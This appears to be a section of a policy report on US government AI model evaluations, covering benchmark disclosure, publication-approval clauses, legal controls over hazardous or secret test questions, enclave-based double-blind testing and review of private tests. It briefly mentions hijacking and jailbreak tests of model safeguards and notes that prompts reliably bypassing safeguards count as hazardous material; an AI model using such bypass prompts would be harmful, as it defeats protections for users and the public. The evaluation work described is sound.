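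| Test | Are the tasks public? | What CAISI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA, FrontierScience | Yes | Who made each test, what it measures and how CAISI scored it |
| CTF-Archive and three mathematics sets | Yes | The outside source of the problems, their number and the scoring |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set | No | The maker, the subject and a warning that a few outsiders may have seen the tasks |
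| PortBench | No | The task, which is to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, and the scoring |
| HijackEval | No | The simulated office, 4 malicious goals, 3 routes of attack and 31 public attacks |
| Hacking safeguards | No | 30 requests, their general subjects and the use of 30 public jailbreaks |
| Biology safeguards | No | That the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy |

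Outsiders can rerun the public tests but have to trust CAISI on the private ones. In the May assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within five percentage points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the other three, two of which were private. Private tasks are better evidence in one respect, since developers are less likely to have trained on them. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would let readers judge the test's design without seeing the tasks.

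Neither publication names a contractor. CAISI credits outside benchmark makers, including OpenAI and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, and describes PortBench and HijackEval as its own. That description does not show whether contractors wrote any of the tasks. The general data clause requires the government to keep an evaluator's authorised copyright notice on copies of the evaluator's work. But publishing a score does not copy the test, so an evaluator that wants credit has to ask for it in the contract.

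Even these assessments depended partly on special access. In July, CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using versions with some safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers presumably arranged the access. CAISI did not say whether either company reviewed the figures before publication. A report on an open model can therefore include results covered by another company's confidentiality agreement.

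### Approval and independence

The argument against approval clauses is that they let officials block a report because it is embarrassing. An agency might have promoted a model that then does badly, or might want good relations with its developer. The public also doesn't see the refusals, so it doesn't know that the published results are a favourable selection. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may also soften its findings before anyone asks it to.

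In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal court held that a publication clause in a government research contract violated the First Amendment. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute wanted Stanford to accept the clause in a contract for research on an artificial heart. It required the university to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings that might mislead people or harm the agency, and the contracting officer could object. Stanford refused and lost the contract. The court ruled against the clause partly because its terms were so vague that researchers could not know what they were free to say.

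The decision came from a trial court and concerned unclassified university research, so an evaluation company could not rely on it with much confidence. The government also has better reasons for secrecy in some model tests than it had in the heart study. A report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. It may contain information that the agency promised to protect, and developers that give access voluntarily can withdraw it. The government may also want to prevent people from combining several harmless facts to work out a sensitive one, a common argument for controlling unclassified defence information.

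These reasons justify reviewing particular details, but not the general power to refuse that the special-works clause and the defence clause provide. Neither clause lists acceptable grounds for refusal. Under the codified defence clause, contractors are to submit requests at least 10 business days before the planned release, but the contracting officer has no deadline for answering. For results about a new model, a delay of a few months can do as much damage as a refusal, because by then customers will have chosen the model or its successor will be out.

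For pre-release tests, the developer's approval may restrict evaluators more than the government's. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. It said its other published reports had not required this approval. The disclosure let readers take the condition into account, which they cannot do when a contract also keeps the review secret.

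A fixed review period would meet most of the government's concerns with less harm to the evaluator's independence. Research contracts between universities and companies commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to read a draft, and the overhauled Part 27 expressly allows time limits on a contractor's release of special works. An evaluation contract could give the agency and the developer 30 days to identify confidential information, dangerous details and factual errors, and treat silence as consent. The agency and the developer could require the evaluator to remove specific passages but not to change its conclusions, and the evaluator could disclose in the report that it had removed material. A developer may reasonably want more time to fix a security flaw, so the contract could allow one extension for that purpose.

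An approval clause does not stop an evaluator's employees from telling the government about a serious danger. Federal law protects contractors' employees from reprisal for giving Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but not for giving it to a newspaper.

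## Keeping hazardous and secret test material under control

An agency can publish a model's score without releasing the test questions. Some questions could help a person cause harm, and others are harmless but stop working as a test once a model has trained on them.

### Hazard and contamination

Hazardous material includes practical advice on handling dangerous pathogens or chemicals, working attack code, and prompts that reliably bypass a model's safeguards. The answer key is often more dangerous than the questions because it contains the solutions. Transcripts can be more dangerous still, since a capable model may add details that the evaluator's experts never wrote down.

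Evaluators can reduce the risk by leaving out the most hazardous items. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers standard laboratory methods and omits a small amount of material that its makers judged too hazardous. NIST's 2024 notice also asked for uplift studies built on "peaceful proxy" tasks, which are harmless procedures that call for similar skills. Both approaches make the measurement less direct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats a VCT score as evidence of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

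Contamination happens when test items reach a model's training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student peeking at the exam paper. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and later work showing that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

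Testing can itself leak the material, because running a test through a developer's ordinary online service shows the developer the questions. The developer may promise not to log them, but the evaluator cannot easily check.

An agency should know whether its test material is hazardous, secret or both, because the right controls differ. A developer with good security may be able to hold hazardous biology questions safely, but it should not hold questions meant for testing its next model. The two risks also last for different lengths of time. An evaluator can publish harmless mathematics problems once it replaces them, but an answer key on handling a dangerous pathogen is just as hazardous after it is retired.

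### What data rights leave open

Unlimited rights allow a government to release a test but do not require it to. They also do not require the evaluator to keep the test secret, and the evaluator may normally publish its new work under the general civilian clause.

Suppose CAISI buys 300 biology questions under that clause, adds nothing about secrecy, and keeps its own copy in a safe. If no other law applied, the evaluator could still sell the questions to an AI company and post them online without breaking the contract.

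Narrower data rights don't help the agency, because they restrict the government for the evaluator's benefit. The evaluator can still keep as many copies as it likes.

Owning the copyright in test material helps only a little in controlling it. Copyright does not cover the laboratory method that an answer describes, and a lawsuit over a leaked test usually comes too late. Control therefore depends on other means.

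| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government information whose release could damage national security | People and firms with authorised access | Shuts out most developers and outside experts |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects | Agencies, and contractors through their contracts | No uniform clause for civilian contracts yet |
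| Export controls | Listed technology and software, and some help with weapons | Anyone handling the controlled material | Many test questions probably fall outside, and publication can end the control |
| Contract terms | Whatever the parties specify | The parties | Breaches are hard to detect |

### Classification

Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets the main US rules on classification. An authorised official may classify information that the government owns, controls or had produced, if the official can identify or describe damage to national security that its release could be expected to cause. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems important to national security.

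The official can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the same standard. A set of ordinary virology questions might qualify if it showed which steps in making a weapon the government considers hardest.

Contamination alone is a poor reason to classify a test. An agency would have to argue that losing the test would damage national security, which is plausible for a unique test of attacks on military networks but not for a set of general chemistry questions. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

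A contractor that handles classified questions needs a facility clearance, cleared staff and approved computers, and people who disclose the questions can go to prison. These are the strongest controls available, but they do not cover all of an evaluator's material. The government generally cannot classify a question bank that the evaluator wrote for its own business before the contract, because the government neither commissioned nor controls the bank. The exception is information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produces it.

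Classification also makes a test harder to use. The agency cannot send classified questions to a model through a commercial online service, so it needs a copy of the model on an approved system. Many of the virologists and security researchers best placed to find mistakes in the questions have no clearance. Sharing with UK AISI would require an arrangement between the two governments, and British staff would need their own clearances.

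### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is sensitive information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows to be protected, even though it isn't classified. It includes only information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses. The National Archives keeps a registry of the types that qualify, according to the Federal Register (2025).

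An agency therefore cannot apply the CUI label just because it wants to keep test questions from becoming known. Questions that reveal weaknesses in critical infrastructure may fit an existing category, and so may a private question bank that an evaluator supplied in confidence. Harmless questions that an agency's own staff wrote are harder to fit into a category. CUI rules also do not cover information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not receive from an agency or create for one. They do not cover the evaluator's original copy of its private question bank, even if the agency's copy is CUI.

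Where the CUI label applies, holders may generally share the material only for a lawful government purpose. That would stop an evaluator from selling the questions to an AI company, provided the evaluator's contract imposes the CUI rules.

Civilian contracts often do this inconsistently. The defence department has its own clause and a certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity, while civilian agencies have improvised, as Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul's CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* explains. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed a common rule. The agency would list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, according to an article in the National Law Review. The rule would cover commercial contracts, exempting only off-the-shelf items. It could therefore apply to CAISI's biology benchmarks, which NIST sought to buy as commercial services.

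The rule would require contractors to meet NIST's security standard SP 800-171 and report unauthorised access within 72 hours of discovering it. Lawyers told Starks (2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*) that it could be final as early as the end of 2026. As of early December, no final version appears to have been issued. An industry source complained to Starks that agencies do not always mark controlled unclassified information (CUI) clearly. Evaluation contracts would be prone to unclear marking, because an official may not know whether a test question is sensitive until a specialist has read the answer.

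Until then, a civilian agency can rely on a more basic clause on contractors' computer systems. The FAR overhaul renumbered it from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. The clause requires simple precautions, such as limiting access to authorised users and wiping discarded drives, for contractor systems that hold non-public contract information. It protects the questions from intruders but doesn't stop the evaluator from publishing them.

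### Export controls and foreign staff

US export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including some information needed to produce listed pathogens, chemicals and equipment. The State Department's rules cover military technology.

An answer key that solves a specific production problem for a listed pathogen might count as controlled technology, though a general question about how viruses enter cells is unlikely to. The evaluator has to classify each item separately, because one controlled answer can restrict who may open the whole file.

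Sending an export-controlled answer to a reviewer in Paris is an export. Showing it to a French citizen at a laboratory in Boston also counts as an export under the "deemed export" rule, unless that person has permanent residence or certain kinds of protected status. Whether the evaluator needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's country. The evaluator can keep controlled items in a separate file and give access only to staff who may lawfully see them. It cannot simply hire only citizens, because US employment law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

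The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not apply to unclassified information that is already public, and an author does not normally need a licence to publish unclassified information. An evaluator might therefore need a licence to show one answer to a foreign colleague, but not to post the entire test online. The State Department's rules are stricter, and generally require approval before someone makes controlled military data public. Neither set of rules prevents contamination, because an American developer can receive the questions in the United States and train on them without exporting anything.

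British and EU export rules apply mainly when technology leaves their territory, and they have no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A European evaluator may need permission to send hazardous items to CAISI, even if all its own staff could read them freely.

### Storage, return and subcontractors

A contract can protect material that none of these regimes covers, and it may be the only protection for a harmless but secret mathematics test. The agency and evaluator can agree where the files will be stored, who may open them, and whether the evaluator may keep, sell or publish its copy. Under the overhauled FAR, limits on a contractor's use of new data need a basis in the agency's own supplement, so the contracting officer should settle that before award.

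The terms should cover the everyday ways test questions leak. A biologist might paste a draft question into a chatbot to improve the wording, or an engineer might send failed test runs to an outside debugging service. A ban on "disclosure to third parties" probably covers both, but staff may not think of either as disclosure. A rule listing the approved AI tools would be easier to follow.

#### Return and deletion

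At the end of the contract, the agency can require the evaluator to return or delete the questions, answer keys and transcripts. The agency should also specify what happens to backups, since many companies cannot edit them one file at a time. A common compromise is to let backups expire on their normal schedule and forbid anyone to restore them in the meantime. The evaluator can certify that it has deleted everything, but the agency has no reliable way to prove that no copy remains, and people will remember some of the questions.

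Deletion can also conflict with the evaluator's need to prove what it owned before the contract. Under the defence clause, for example, it needs records to justify its restrictive markings. The evaluator could delete the files but keep a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the file's contents. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but in a dispute someone can recompute it from the agency's copy to confirm that the file is unchanged. A third party should record the hashes at the start so that both sides trust the date.

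#### Passing the duties down

A restriction on the evaluator does not automatically bind its subcontractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's general data clause requires the evaluator to obtain data rights from them, but not to impose secrecy on them. An agency therefore needs a "flow-down" term, which requires the evaluator to put the same secrecy duties into its subcontracts.

Many people see a test before it is finished. For the VCT, SecureBio recruited 68 experts, who submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and non-experts tried to answer them using web searches so that SecureBio could discard the easy ones. Virologists then answered sets of questions to provide a human baseline. Any of these people could have leaked a question, and the web searches may have revealed parts of questions to search companies. The final test kept only 322 questions,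 but the rejected ones can be just as hazardous, so the flow-down term should also cover drafts.

Cloud companies and AI developers are harder to bind to the agency's restrictions than freelance virologists, because they usually insist on their own terms. If a provider will not accept them, the evaluator may have to encrypt the files itself or use another provider. The agency can also require the evaluator to name everyone with access, which narrows the search for the source of a leak.

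### Requests for the questions themselves

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a member of the public can ask an agency for a secret test. Properly classified questions are exempt, but a Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) marking is not an exemption, so the agency must find a separate legal ground for withholding material marked CUI.

An agency would probably rely on the exemption for confidential commercial information to withhold a contractor's test questions. Unlimited rights make that exemption harder to claim, because a contractor that has given the agency permission to release the test to anyone will struggle to show that it expected confidentiality. A clause that keeps the questions confidential despite the unlimited rights would help.

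Questions that agency staff wrote are harder to withhold, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man requested data on the effects of explosions at a naval base. The Navy feared the data would help an attacker and withheld it under an exemption for internal personnel rules and practices. The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy, limiting that exemption to matters such as hiring and discipline. CAISI would face the same difficulty with an unclassified test of dangerous knowledge. It might argue that an exemption for internal deliberations or law-enforcement records applies, but a finished test is not clearly either. If release would endanger national security, classifying the test is safer.

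An agency could instead buy only the results and leave the test on the evaluator's servers, where US disclosure law generally does not apply to it. The agency would then depend on that evaluator for every later test.

In Britain, the freedom of information exemptions for national security and commercial interests can cover test questions as well as scores, and a separate exemption covers health and safety. The EU's access-to-documents regulation lets the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security. It also protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Either exception could cover the tools that the AI Office wants to keep private.

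### How evaluators share and withhold tests

The usual compromise is an open framework with closed tasks, such as private questions run on Inspect. Some evaluators also publish some of their questions and hold back the rest. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, holds back a set of prompts for its AILuminate safety test, which no model had processed before a pilot in 2026. Suppliers wrote these prompts under strict nondisclosure terms, and most members of the groups that designed the test did not receive them.

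A held-out set of questions can reveal contamination. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult held-out ones, it was probably trained on the public questions or on something close to them. But testing gradually exposes the held-out questions too, so the evaluator has to add new ones.

#### Access to the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio shares the VCT with selected groups instead of putting the full set online. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the test, lists safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology as eligible. The announcement sets no conditions on how recipients store the test or whether they share it.

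SecureBio's access form for a related dataset shows what such conditions can look like. The dataset is a collection of biology papers for testing methods that make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Applicants are asked for their affiliations and the names of all collaborators, and may not share the data beyond that group without permission. SecureBio also invites them to write in if they have not received the data within 24 hours, which leaves little time for vetting. That may be enough for a collection of papers, but new troubleshooting questions with answers need more careful checks.

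Vetting who gets access to test questions controls hazardous material better than it keeps the questions out of models' training data. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licensed evaluations to several leading AI companies in 2025. A company's safety team works in the same organisation as the people who train its models, so a government that relies on the VCT depends partly on developers to keep the questions out of training data. SecureBio also has non-public benchmarks, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The Beam report covers that test too, so developers evidently sometimes use it even though it is non-public.

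The Frontier Model Forum used a different safeguard for a bacterial benchmark from Nemesys Insights, a member of the EU consortium on chemical and biological risks. It held back the dataset of about 1,000 prompts and the associated research papers for an information hazard review. Such a review can still prevent harm because it happens before anyone outside has a copy.

#### The international working group

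Governments and evaluators in different countries also need to compare methods without exchanging dangerous content. In 2026 NTI, an American security nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, convened a group for this purpose. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the participants come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological tests of AI. SecureBio gives the group technical advice. Participation is by invitation, and the conveners do not publish the membership list.

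Participants may present or discuss only material that is already lawfully public. They may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards, biological protocols or non-public benchmark content, and removing names from restricted material does not make it acceptable. The group also bars exchanges of "technical data or technology", terms from US export law. Limiting discussion to public, high-level material should keep most of it outside export controls, which would otherwise make a meeting of Chinese and American evaluators very difficult.

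The group can still do useful work under these rules. It plans to agree on what a report should disclose about a model's settings, tools and scoring. A model may score differently at "high" reasoning effort than at "max", and evaluators do not always report which they used. The group also plans to examine whether published tests measure what their makers intend. But its members cannot show one another the private questions, so they cannot check one another's secret answer keys for errors.

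### Testing without handing anything over

Evaluators and developers often have to decide whether the evaluator will risk sending its questions to the developer or the developer will risk sending a valuable model to the evaluator. CAISI faces this choice regularly. When NIST announced expanded agreements with developers, it said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

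In March 2026 CAISI and OpenMined agreed to research ways to test a model while keeping the model, data or benchmark confidential. The research will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for computing on data that its owners do not want to share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work is expected to inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not require any developer to accept such a test.

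A pilot in August 2026, in which CAISI was not a named partner, shows how this can work. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used the reserved AILuminate prompts to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model with its own private prompts. The tests took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

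1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party compares this with the software it expects and proceeds only if they match.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each also uploads the code it needs.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may hide sensitive lines if the software confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
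5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

AVERI did not see the model's weights, and Google was not supposed to be able to see the prompts or responses. This evaluation went much further than a 2024 trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, which used an old public model and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the earlier trial as useful practice that protected no real secrets.

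The pilot still required trust in Google. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the partners could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted these limitations. A government with a more sensitive test might insist on a different cloud company and an independent verification service.

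Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle, since Trask and colleagues put it below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. Larger models will also need many linked machines, which the pilot did not use.

Enclaves prevent contamination much better than they control hazardous material. AVERI's staff still received the model's responses for marking, and some prompts were about weapons and cyberattacks. An evaluator therefore needs the same storage rules, staff checks and deletion terms for those transcripts as after any other test.

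### Checking a test that few people can see

Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Even carefully reviewed questions can have wrong answers, and Epoch AI had to correct a large share of its hardest mathematics problems. SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the VCT's expert answer keys. The models may have been wrong, but once they outperform most experts, a disagreement could also mean that the key is wrong. Outside virologists can't help determine which is wrong if they can't see the question.

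Developers sometimes withhold more than safety requires. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They accepted that some details could help an attacker but doubted that this explained all the secrecy. In one trial, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold seems to require a score of 125%. Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores, which would have explained the threshold without helping anyone make a weapon.

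Ho and Berg found publicly described benchmarks easier to interpret, partly because they usually come with example questions. An evaluator can publish a few harmless samples even when it keeps the rest private. But if it picks them itself, it may choose the clearest ones and give readers too favourable an impression. An outsider should draw the samples at random, and a specialist should remove any that are hazardous.

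Samples are also a weak check for errors. Suppose a suite of 300 questions has 15 wrong answers. A random sample of 20 questions has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. With 60 questions, the chance falls to about 3%, but publishing 60 questions reveals a fifth of the test.

Vetted reviewers are better for this purpose because they can read all 300 questions without making any public. They should be independent of the evaluator, and their agreement should let them publish the number and seriousness of the faults they find. Otherwise, an evaluator could use their names as an endorsement while a nondisclosure clause kept their criticisms private. The reviewers may also be potential competitors, or there may be so few of them that they know the people who wrote the questions. An agency can widen its choice of reviewers by giving them different parts of the suite, which also limits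 what any one of them could leak.

If a test is secret only to prevent contamination, the agency can promise to publish the questions when it retires them. Outsiders can then check past results, and an evaluator that knows its work will become public has a stronger reason to get the answers right. Hazardous items need permanent restrictions, so a second team of vetted experts should review them before the agency relies on the scores.
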